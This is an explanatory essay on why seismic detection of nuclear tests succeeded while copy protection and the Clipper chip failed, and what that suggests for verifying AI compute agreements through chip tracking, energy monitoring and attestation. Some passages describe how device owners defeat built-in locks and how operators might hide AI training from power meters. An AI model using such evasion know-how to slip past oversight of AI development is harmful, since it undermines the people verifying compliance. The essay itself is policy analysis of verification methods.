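# Why detecting physical events proved easier than restricting general-purpose computation

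## Detecting an act and restricting a machine

Governments can enforce a technical prohibition by detecting the forbidden act and responding to it, or by ensuring that equipment will not perform it. Since the middle of the twentieth century they have tried both. They became good at detecting underground nuclear explosions, and sensors on other continents recorded every nuclear test that North Korea has declared. Governments and companies also tried to limit what people could do with their own computers, above all encrypting messages and copying software, music and films, but most of those schemes failed. People who now argue about rules for artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both histories. Some take the test ban as evidence that outsiders can check compliance with such rules, and others take the failed schemes as evidence that controls on computing hardware do not last.

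### A sensor abroad and a lock at home

AS059, an automated seismic station in western Kazakhstan, recorded the shaking from all six North Korean nuclear tests from more than 3,000 miles away, as the US public radio station WBGO (2017) reported. Nobody in North Korea had to agree to this or install anything. The station did not prevent any of the tests. Detection, in this sense, means only learning that a forbidden act has happened. It gives the verifier (the party that checks whether others keep a rule) grounds for a response, which is a separate step.

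A restriction is a device built or programmed to refuse a forbidden act. Suppose a shop sells a film as an encrypted file, with a player program that will show the film but not copy it. The player must decrypt the film to show it, so the key has to be somewhere on the buyer's computer. According to Cory Doctorow's *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the seller must then stop the buyer from saving the decrypted film, finding the key, sharing the film, and telling others what the keys are or how to find them. The restriction works only until one buyer finds the hidden key, and every buyer has the computer at hand and unlimited time to search.

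These examples differ in two respects. The seismometer detects, while the lock restricts. The seismometer also stands on ground that the bomb's makers do not control, while the lock sits in an owner-held device, meaning one in the physical possession of the person whose use of it the rule limits or reports. These differences do not always occur together. An electricity meter only detects, but it is in the householder's home, and householders tamper with it. Comparing test-ban monitoring with copy protection therefore does not, on its own, show whether the test ban's verifiers did well because they only had to detect or because they kept their instruments out of the other side's possession.

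### What makes a computer general-purpose

A general-purpose computer can run any program its memory and speed allow, including programs its maker did not foresee. In 1936, before such computers existed, the mathematician Alan Turing described "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". It reads a coded description of another machine and carries out, step by step, what that machine would have done. Andrew Hodges explains in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* that once a machine reaches a fixed, limited degree of complexity, it needs only more storage to handle more laborious tasks. The same circuits can balance accounts or guess passwords, depending on the program, which is itself data.

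A processor uses the same small set of instructions to play a film and to copy it. These instructions add, compare and move numbers, and none is specific to either job, so it is awkward to forbid one use and keep the rest.

Having the machine inspect each whole program before running it also fails in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Any automatic inspector that always gives an answer will therefore refuse some harmless programs or pass some forbidden ones. A manufacturer can avoid the need for such an inspector by having the machine run only programs from an approved list, as game consoles do. But the hardware is still general-purpose. Doctorow describes such an "appliance" as a complete computer with extra software that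 stops its owner from choosing what to run, and anyone who removes that software gets the complete computer back.

Doctorow contrasts this with ordinary product regulation. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars, and the cars still work as cars. But nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, and he thinks computers are like wheels in this respect. Doctorow campaigns against these controls and calls them spyware, but a reader can accept his account of the engineering without sharing his politics.

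### The three historical cases

**Test-ban monitoring.** A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 10 September 1996 extended the ban to underground tests but has still not entered into force (International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty's worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), operates anyway. It detected all six declared North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, according to *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* by the CTBTO, which runs the network.

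**Key escrow** means depositing copies of encryption keys so that authorities can later read protected messages. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary American scheme built around a device called the Clipper chip, and the White House (1994) then approved the design as a federal standard. Few people outside government bought the devices, and the scheme was defunct by 1996.

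**Copy protection** refers to technical measures that try to stop buyers from copying or freely using digital works. Copying kept getting easier throughout the period when companies were trying these measures. Software publishers began with deliberately defective floppy disks. The World Intellectual Property Organization's Copyright Treaty of 1996 gave later measures legal backing, and in 2005 Sony was caught selling music CDs that secretly installed blocking software on customers' computers.

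### Training, chips and thresholds

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well on example data. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and AI chips are processors that do this very fast. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

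A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run's total FLOP measures how much computing it used. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would give the same performance. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts.

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an AI rule applies. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set one at 10²⁶ FLOP: as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recounts, companies planning larger training runs had to notify the government, until the order's reversal in January 2025. Some arithmetic gives a feel for the number. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40 percent of that, then 10,000 of them reach the threshold in

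10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. A run of that size is an industrial undertaking. But Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements with outright ceilings on training, and these range from 10²⁷ FLOP down to 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 chips would reach the lowest ceiling in three days, and 100 chips would reach it in 290. The choice of threshold therefore settles whether a verifier has to look for a large industrial site or for something much smaller.

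Training compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, calls it a useful but imperfect proxy in its *Summary* (2026). One reason it is imperfect, according to Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), is that some models gain new abilities when they use more compute at inference, without a new training run.

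AI chips are more specialised than desktop computers but raise the same difficulty. MIRI observes that most chips that run AI can also train it, and Daley notes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. But training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than inference usually does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working prototype that exploits this difference by capping the bandwidth between chips, so that they can serve customers but cannot take part in a large training run. Unusually for a restriction, the cap does not need to recognise any particular program. The wheel comparison is too pessimistic wherever forbidden work needs some resource that permitted work can do without.

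### Three tools for AI

Energy monitoring infers AI computing from the electricity a site draws and the heat it gives off. Chip tracking follows AI chips from factory to buyer and then checks where they are. The second step is called location verification. Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded.

| Measure | What it does | Who holds the instrument |
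|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring | Detects | The verifier, or a third country |
| Key escrow | Restricts | The user |
| Copy protection | Restricts | The buyer |
| Energy monitoring | Detects | The verifier (satellites), the power company or the data centre's operator |
| Chip tracking | Detects | Makers and sellers at first, then the chip's owner |
| Attestation | Detects | The chip's owner |

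None of the AI tools restricts anything by itself, although a government could attach a restriction to any of them, for instance by requiring chips to stop working when an attestation fails. The tools differ in who holds the instrument. Attestation combines detection with a device the owner holds, and neither the test ban nor copy protection offers direct evidence about that combination. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between security features built into AI chips and separate devices, such as power meters, that inspectors could attach from outside. They note that insecure chips might need replacing before the built-in features were useful, while some external devices could be added to chips already in service.

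The current dispute over chip tracking shows how much it matters whether a control is classed as detection or restriction. NVIDIA, which makes the H100 and has an obvious commercial interest in the matter, cites the Clipper chip in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* as the precedent against building controls into AI hardware. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the American bill of that name forbids kill switches and only requires companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. NVIDIA is mostly attacking a restriction, while the bill's supporters are defending detection, though of chips that customers already have.

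### The thesis and its rival explanations

The argument that joins this history to the AI proposals consists of three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Explosions leave signatures that nobody can suppress.
2. Owners defeat controls on devices they hold.
3. AI governance tools can be ranked by which of these two cases they resemble.

A signature is a measurable physical effect that distinguishes an activity from innocent ones. The claim that nobody can reliably hide an explosion is defensible only above a certain size, because every monitoring method has a detection threshold, a size below which it can no longer reliably find or identify an event. The CTBTO (2026) puts the threshold of its International Monitoring System (IMS) at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 an American official accused China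 of having hidden a very small test on 22 June 2020 by decoupling, which means firing the explosion inside a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. No other government had confirmed the charge when the Polish Institute of International Affairs published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) later that month. The IMS recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but the CTBTO cannot determine their cause from its data.

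The claim about owners also needs careful wording, because if it means that owners always defeat the locks, one lock that held for years would refute it. A more useful version would specify how much skill and money an attack takes, and whether one person's success opens the same lock for everyone else.

Ranking the AI tools by their resemblance to the historical cases assumes some explanation of why those cases turned out differently. There are at least three candidates: physics, possession of the device, and political circumstances. The history alone does not easily separate them, because test-ban monitoring had favorable physics, instruments out of the tester's reach, and governments willing to accept it, while copy protection had none of these. AI tools have some of these advantages and lack others, so the three explanations lead to different predictions about them.

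If physics explains the contrast, the question for any tool is whether the forbidden activity has a distinctive physical signature. An explosion unavoidably sends energy through rock, whereas copying a file looks from the outside much like any other computing. AI training may be closer to the explosion because it alternates between heavy computing and communication about once a second, which creates a rhythm in a data centre's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how well a meter can detect that rhythm when the operator is trying to hide it.

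Ranking instruments by who possesses them gives a different order. North Korea had no physical access to AS059, but a customer can open a computer. On this view, it hardly matters whether an instrument detects or restricts, and a power meter inside the operator's own building deserves as much suspicion as a lock inside a chip. A satellite would keep its advantage because the operator cannot reach it.

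The political explanation puts less weight on the engineering. A small number of states negotiated the test ban, and they could tolerate some doubt about very small explosions. Copy protection had to work against millions of customers who had no part in negotiating it, and a single leaked copy could defeat it. Daley adds that instruments can reduce uncertainty about cheating, but governments decide how much uncertainty to accept. If these political conditions made the difference, the same meter or chip could succeed under one agreement and fail under another, and ranking tools by their design would do little to predict which will last.

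## The case that physics made test-ban monitoring work

Physics explains the contrast only if an underground explosion both disturbs the surrounding rock in a way the tester cannot prevent and can be told from an earthquake by a distant observer. Nobody seriously doubted that explosions disturbed the rock, but learning to tell them from earthquakes took about thirty years. In 1959, some leading experts thought small tests might always escape detection.

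### From the explosion to the seismogram

A nuclear device exploded deep in rock releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. The heat vaporises the nearest rock, and the hot gas drives a shock wave outward that crushes and cracks the rock beyond. The shock weakens as it spreads through a growing volume, until it can no longer break the rock, which only compresses and springs back. Beyond that point the disturbance is an ordinary seismic wave, which can cross the planet.

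The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains the seismology. P waves travel fastest and push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. S waves move at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves stay near the top of the crust. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction at once, so it makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, and this sideways motion makes strong S waves and surface waves. Most methods for telling explosions from earthquakes depend on this difference.

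Between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, P waves hardly weaken with distance because they travel through the deep Earth. Stations outside a large country can therefore monitor its interior. Within about 1,600 kilometres, the waves travel through the crust and the top of the mantle. Stations at this range pick up much smaller events, but the rock there varies from place to place and distorts the waves, so analysts have to calibrate each region before they can trust the readings.

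A good station records tens or even hundreds of signals a day, many of them local. Analysts first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then locate it. If a station is 720 kilometres from the source and P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second, the P wave arrives after 90 seconds and the slower S wave after 150. An analyst can calculate the distance from the 60-second gap. If the station is an array, a group of seismometers spread over several kilometres, the wave reaches one side before the other, which also gives the direction. With several stations, a computer adjusts a trial latitude, longitude, depth and time until the predicted arrival times match the recorded ones.

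Errors in locating an event come from misreading the arrival of weak seismic waves and from wrong assumptions about how fast the waves travel through particular rocks. Earlier events at known positions help correct those assumptions. By 2012 seismologists working on Eurasia could place small events within an area of 1,000 square kilometres or less. The test-ban treaty would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

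### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Detecting seismic events is easier than identifying them. One international summary lists more than 600 earthquakes a day, and miners set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and lowering that threshold by one unit raises the number about tenfold. A more sensitive network therefore detects many more earthquakes that somebody has to rule out.

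Nobody digs a test shaft ten kilometres deep, so analysts can rule out a nuclear test if a seismic event is definitely deeper than that. They estimate depth from the delay between the direct P wave and an echo that first travels up and bounces off the surface. But many earthquakes are shallow, and others are too weak to produce a visible echo.

Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb, from the size of the P wave and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from the size of the surface waves. A shallow earthquake has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb, so comparing the two magnitudes helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. This works well for large events, but the surface waves of a small explosion are hard to detect above the background noise.

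To tell small explosions from earthquakes, analysts compare P and S waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 kilometres. Explosions have a higher ratio of P to S. The National Research Council's committee gave examples in which this comparison identified explosions of only a few tons. In places such as the Middle East, S waves fade faster than P waves, so an earthquake can resemble an explosion by the time its waves reach a station, unless analysts correct for the local rock.

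Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do. Nuclear fission produces several radioactive forms of this gas, and because xenon hardly reacts with anything, it can escape through cracks in the rock. The proportions of the different forms help analysts distinguish a bomb from a reactor and estimate when the explosion happened. But the gas may stay underground, or the wind may carry it past every station, and reactors that make medical isotopes set off a few of the network's highest-level alerts each year. The committee judged that at least half of underground tests near one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) or larger might release enough xenon for stations beyond the test site to detect.

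These methods support the physical explanation because they draw on different properties of the event. To disguise an explosion as an earthquake, a tester would need to change its apparent depth, strengthen its S waves and surface waves relative to its P waves, and keep the gas underground. Weakening the whole signal is a simpler aim, and arguments about evasion have mostly concerned that.

### How the experts changed their minds

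Experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to decide whether anyone could monitor a test ban. They proposed a network of roughly 170 land stations and ten ships. They believed that this network, with inspectors visiting the sites of doubtful events, could detect and identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more. They had little evidence about underground explosions and relied heavily on Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957 that was the first the United States had fully contained underground.

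American tests in Nevada in October 1958 contradicted the estimate. They produced weaker signals for their size than Rainier had led the experts to expect, so a 5-kiloton explosion would look like a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are more common. The experts had also counted on using the direction of the first ground movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion initially pushes the ground away from itself everywhere, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But noise often hid that first movement in weak recordings. In January 1959 the American government told the Soviet Union that the Geneva network would face many more doubtful events than the experts had assumed.

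In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that firing a nuclear device inside a sufficiently large cavity could weaken its seismic signal about 300-fold, making a test harder to detect. RAND was a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, had encouraged the work. Soviet delegates were suspicious of the idea, but chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine soon showed that the effect was real.

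The American government therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three at most. The treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground testing. The gap was small enough that one can blame politics, but the negotiators needed inspections because nobody could reliably identify small events from a distance. Explosions left the same signature in 1963 as they do now, but seismologists did not yet know how explosions and earthquakes differed in many kinds of rock.

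The United States paid for much of that knowledge through Vela Uniform, a research programme that the Defense Department started after a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner reported in 1959. Seismology had until then been a small academic field with old and mismatched instruments. Vela Uniform equipped about 120 stations in some 60 countries with identical seismographs, so researchers could compare records from around the world. It also paid for experimental explosions and large arrays of seismometers, including one in Montana with 525 instruments. By the end of the 1960s researchers had shown that comparing mb with Ms separated most larger explosions from earthquakes, and data from the new stations had helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics.

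Test-ban monitoring needed very little Soviet cooperation. Waves from Soviet tests reached instruments in other countries, and researchers could practice on earthquakes. Monitoring improved even during years when the US and Soviet governments agreed on very little about verification, which is some of the best evidence that physics made it work.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

The next treaty was harder to verify. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, so verifiers had to measure an explosion's size as well as recognise it. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, reports that both governments considered themselves bound by the limit although the Senate had not approved the treaty.

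Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, meaning the energy it releases, from its body-wave magnitude. For explosions in good contact with hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan, northern India and at Lop Nur, China's test site, the National Research Council gives the relation

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A tenfold larger explosion therefore raises the magnitude by 0.75 and makes the P wave about 5.6 times as large. The constant 4.45 depends on the region. For Nevada it is 4.05, because the hotter rock beneath the western United States absorbs more of the P wave.

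Much of the argument turned on that difference of 0.4. A Soviet test at exactly the permitted 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) ≈ 6.08.

An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 510 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit more than threefold. The American government did correct for the difference between the regions, but officials and seismologists argued for years about how large the correction should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit several times. Many academic seismologists replied that the correction was too small and that the tests were consistent with the limit.

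Measurements at the test sites largely settled the matter. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both teams could use a cable lowered into a hole near the device, instead of distant seismic waves, to measure the yield. The shock crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing showed the strength of the shock and therefore the yield. The results supported the seismologists who had argued for a larger correction. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

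The episode complicates the claim that physics alone made monitoring work. Seismologists had inferred most of the correction from a distance, using what they knew about the Earth's interior, but governments accepted it only after one side had let the other bring instruments to its test site. Still, the cooperation had a lasting effect, because one good measurement at a site improves the reading of every past and future explosion there, including those measured without the host's help.

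### The network and North Korea

Test-ban negotiators in the 1990s could draw on this research when they designed the IMS. The full plan has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive material, 60 detect sound too low for people to hear, and 11 monitor the oceans for the sound of explosions. Sixteen laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities. Only three stations were certified in October 2000. The CTBTO (2026) now counts 307 certified facilities.

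Some of these stations stand in the countries they help to monitor, so a host government could try to tamper with them. The CTBTO authenticates the data and equips its stations to detect intrusion. Geography helps at least as much, because a government that tampered with a station on its own soil would still have to deal with recordings from its neighbours and from thousands of seismometers that scientists run for earthquake research. The CTBTO distributes the data but leaves it to the treaty's members to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and they often use their own secret sources as well.

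The network's best-known detections are of North Korea's six nuclear tests. The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1 on the IMS scale, and the last, in September 2017, about 6.1. North Korea's old, hard rock transmits seismic waves efficiently, so the formula for Kazakhstan is a reasonable guide. It gives yields of about 0.3 kilotons for 2006 and 160 for 2017, although other methods give a wide range for 2017. Seismologists located the 2006 test even though the network was far from complete and the explosion was so small that many analysts thought the device had partly failed.

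The gas evidence was less consistent. An IMS station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan detected it 55 days after the February 2013 test. No IMS station detected any after the 2009 test. A verifier who required radioactive proof could not have reached a conclusion about that test, even though the seismic evidence for an explosion was clear.

North Korea has never signed the test-ban treaty and did not help anyone to monitor it, so its consent cannot explain why others detected its tests. Other countries did have to agree to host stations, but that is a much weaker condition than agreement by the tester. However, North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to believe in them. The detection of all six shows what monitoring can do when the tester does not try to muffle the explosion, but critics are mainly concerned about muffled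 tests.

### The limits that critics point to

The Office of Technology Assessment accepted in 1988 that, under a total ban, there would always be some explosive yield below which seismic methods could not give high confidence. It explained that this yield was hard to state because networks of the time could detect and identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody disguised them, but a verifier wants to be confident of catching disguised tests too.

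The chance of detecting a test also rises gradually with the size of the explosion. The National Research Council estimated that in 2007 the primary IMS stations had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in favourable rock in Asia, Europe or North Africa, but only a 10 percent chance at 35 tons. Verifiers tend to quote the 90-ton figure, but a country planning to cheat would care more about the 35-ton figure because a test that small would probably escape detection. Repeated testing raises the risk of being caught, because three tests that each have a 90 percent chance of escaping have only a 73 percent chance of all escaping. Countries have usually needed several tests to develop a weapon.

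The committee considered explosions of a few kilograms to perhaps a hundred kilograms, which weapon scientists call hydronuclear tests, essentially impossible to detect from a distance, and this is not disputed. It also could not identify a significant advantage to a country from testing below one ton. Whether a treaty with such gaps is acceptable is a political judgement.

Decoupling is the more serious technical objection because it can bring a much larger explosion below the threshold. In an ordinary test, the device is in close contact with the rock, so much of the shock passes directly into the rock. In a large cavity, the explosion first heats and compresses the gas inside. If the pressure on the walls stays low enough, the rock flexes without breaking, and the seismic wave is much weaker. Seismologists express the effect as a decoupling factor, which is the actual yield divided by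 the yield estimated from the seismic signal.

The United States measured the effect of decoupling with two nuclear explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton test in October 1964, left a cavity, and in December 1966 scientists fired the 0.38-kiloton Sterling test inside it. Distant instruments recorded waves as strong as those expected from a 5.4-ton explosion in close contact with the rock, which gives a decoupling factor of about 70, plus or minus 8. This is far less than Latter's figure of 300 but still a large reduction. The result supports critics who say that decoupling can hide a test of several hundred tons from a distant network.

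It is unclear how far one can extrapolate from Sterling. It remains the largest documented reduction in seismic signal, but it used a cavity left by a much larger explosion that every seismologist could detect. A Soviet test in 1976, also in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion, had a yield above one kiloton and reduced the signal by a factor of only 10 to 20. Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock. The committee assumed a factor of 20 to 40 there, based on chemical explosions of at most about 10 tons. Theoretical calculations have tended to overestimate muffling by a factor of 1.8 to 4.

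Decoupling also weakens the high-frequency waves that nearby stations record less than it weakens the low-frequency waves that reach distant ones. It may make xenon more likely to leak, because the explosion does not heat the surrounding rock as an ordinary test does. Someone planning to cheat would have to predict these effects for a particular site with almost no experience to draw on.

Weighing these points, the committee concluded that an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection at 10 percent or less, even with full decoupling. For places that seismologists watch closely, it put the most that anyone could plausibly hide at a few hundred tons, and for the rest of the world at a few kilotons. (It also considered hiding a test among mine blasts and thought this less credible than an earlier committee had in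 2002, because mines fire their charges in rapid sequences that seismologists can recognise.)

These figures put an upper limit on what anyone could hide, and the evidence for such a limit is much stronger than the evidence that nobody can hide anything.

### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

The American accusation against China is the first public case near this ceiling. In a speech printed in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control referred to more than one test and said that China had prepared for some "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He gave no yield for the decoupled test that he dated to 22 June 2020.

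Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added the seismic evidence on 17 February. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and according to Reuters (2026) he ruled out mining blasts and an earthquake.

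The yield formula shows what a magnitude of 2.75 could mean. If the event was an explosion in close contact with hard rock, then

log₁₀(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ −2.27,

so Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tons. If a cavity had cut the signal 70-fold, as in Sterling, the real yield would be about 380 tons.

There is a complication. The factor 0.75 comes from tests above about one kiloton, which testers buried deeper as the yield increased. Nobody is likely to bury a very small test at the depth that this pattern implies, so for magnitudes below 4 the National Research Council replaces 0.75 with 1.0. This gives larger yields:

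| Assumption about the explosion | Yield using 0.75 | Yield using 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Close contact with the rock | 5 tons | 20 tons |
| Cavity in hard rock, signal cut 20 to 40-fold | 110 to 220 tons | 400 to 800 tons |
| Cavity in salt, signal cut 70-fold | 380 tons | 1,400 tons |

The figure of 1,400 tons is probably too high, because no explosion above one kiloton has come close to a 70-fold reduction. The type of rock also matters a good deal. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as part of a salt lake and therefore suitable for decoupling. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock, which favours the middle row. Several entries in the table would fit a test of hundreds of tons. But the calculation assumes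 that the event was an explosion and that it took place in a cavity, so the table is not evidence of either.

China denies the accusation. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called it completely groundless and a pretext for new American tests (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He cited a CTBTO statement of 6 February that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time. This does not clear China, because the network's threshold is about 500 tonnes. By the formula, a 500-tonne explosion in close contact with the rock would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and a P wave nearly 30 times as large as that of the event Yeaw described.

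The CTBTO did not disclose the two tiny events of that day until 17 February. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned them eleven days earlier. However, the two statements are compatible if the CTBTO did not think it could assess events this small. The coordinates it gave for the events are about 60 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's account, more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

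The most informative independent analysis came from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation. Liang recounts that it found P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when analysts have only one good station, and that it could not locate the event precisely. It would neither confirm nor refute a test. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the apparent size at 3 to 15 tonnes, close to the top row of the table.

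Other evidence has not settled the question. Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They regard this as inconclusive, since a test could have happened elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above. Nobody has announced a detection of radioactive gas. Xenon-133 has a half-life of five days, and about 400 half-lives had passed by the time of the accusation, so only samples from 2020 could help. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications.

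The public evidence leaves the case unresolved, and Yeaw's near-certainty needs support from evidence that the American government has not published. The physical explanation predicts this kind of ambiguity. At magnitude 2.75, comparing mb with Ms is of little use, the comparison of P with S waves depends on one station, and there is no gas evidence. If China did test that day, monitoring failed to prove it. But even an excellent cavity could not have made a full test of several kilotons in the same place look like a 5-ton explosion.

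American scientists are now trying to reduce the uncertainty about decoupling. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment focused particularly on detecting decoupled explosions. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and used radioactive tracers to follow the movement of gas. They will use the data to check their models and refine the software that analyses real events. The 2012 committee had asked for this kind of work because so little was known about decoupling outside salt. It had also cautioned that results from chemical explosives are hard to apply to nuclear ones, which have a far higher energy density. The Nevada data should help analysts narrow the range of 20 to 40 for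 hard rock, but analysts will still have to estimate how a nuclear explosion behaves in a hard-rock cavity.

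## The case that owners defeat controls on devices they hold

In test-ban monitoring, verifiers had more chances to practise than evaders did. Seismologists could learn from thousands of earthquakes a year, while a government that wanted to test ways to muffle an explosion had to set one off and risk detection. When the control is built into a device, the owner has the advantage, because they can try one attack after another and the manufacturer normally hears nothing until one works.

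This case usually combines four mechanisms. The owner can examine and alter the device at leisure, forbidden operations look like permitted ones, other people can copy one person's success, and users can switch to a product without the lock. Only the first strictly requires possession, so a failed lock supports the possession explanation only to the extent that the first mechanism caused the failure.

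### Four ways for a lock to fail

A manufacturer has to finish a lock before the first sale, but attackers can work on it ten years later with whatever tools exist by then. Doctorow adds that the manufacturer must hide the lock from the owner, who could otherwise switch it off. He thinks such controls therefore always come to resemble malware. The software that Sony put on 6 million music CDs made the operating system misreport which programs were running. Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console, checked its built-in software for changes and disabled itself if it found any.

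Doctorow uses radio to show why it is hard to separate forbidden operations from permitted ones. Regulators used to rely on a radio keeping its factory properties, because nobody could turn a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter by flipping a switch. Loading a different program is enough to make that kind of change to a software-defined radio. When the American telecommunications regulator first considered such radios, it asked for comments on whether to require them all to contain locked computers.

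When software can be copied, very few people need to be able to break its lock. Early software publishers tried to prevent copying by selling programs on deliberately defective disks, or by making the buyer plug in a small device or look up an answer in a bulky manual. An expert would remove the check and pass on the altered program, which others could use without knowing how the check had worked.

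A lock on computation is in one respect easier to defend than a lock on a film. Once someone breaks the lock on one player and releases the film, people can watch it on machines whose own locks nobody has touched. Breaking a lock that limits what a machine does frees only that machine, so everyone else needs a method they can repeat.

Users can also abandon a product if its controls annoy them. Buyers of protected programs resented backups that did not work and dongles that took up a scarce port, while people with illegal copies had neither problem. Even a perfect lock cannot stop users from leaving, because it restricts only the people who use the product.

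### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a box that connected between a telephone's base and handset and encrypted calls to anyone with a similar box. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the American government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to use the NSA's design and recalled the original boxes. It announced a new model in April 1993, at the same time as the government announced the Clipper chip inside it.

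Each Clipper chip contained a unique permanent key. The government planned to split a copy of it between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. At the start of each call, the two boxes agreed on a temporary key. Each chip then sent a short coded field containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number from the field, and ask both agencies for their parts of the permanent key. With both parts, they could recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the field out, the chips were designed not to decrypt anything until they received a valid one.

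The encryption was meant to be strong against everyone except the government. The temporary key had 80 bits, so an eavesdropper without the government's copy faced 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible keys. The NSA kept the cipher secret and built it into tamper-resistant hardware.

No law limited how strongly Americans could encrypt, so the government could not make them use the Clipper chip, but it did control exports. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a manufacturer needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and strong encryption would not get one. Products with Clipper could be exported freely, which was supposed to persuade manufacturers to adopt it.

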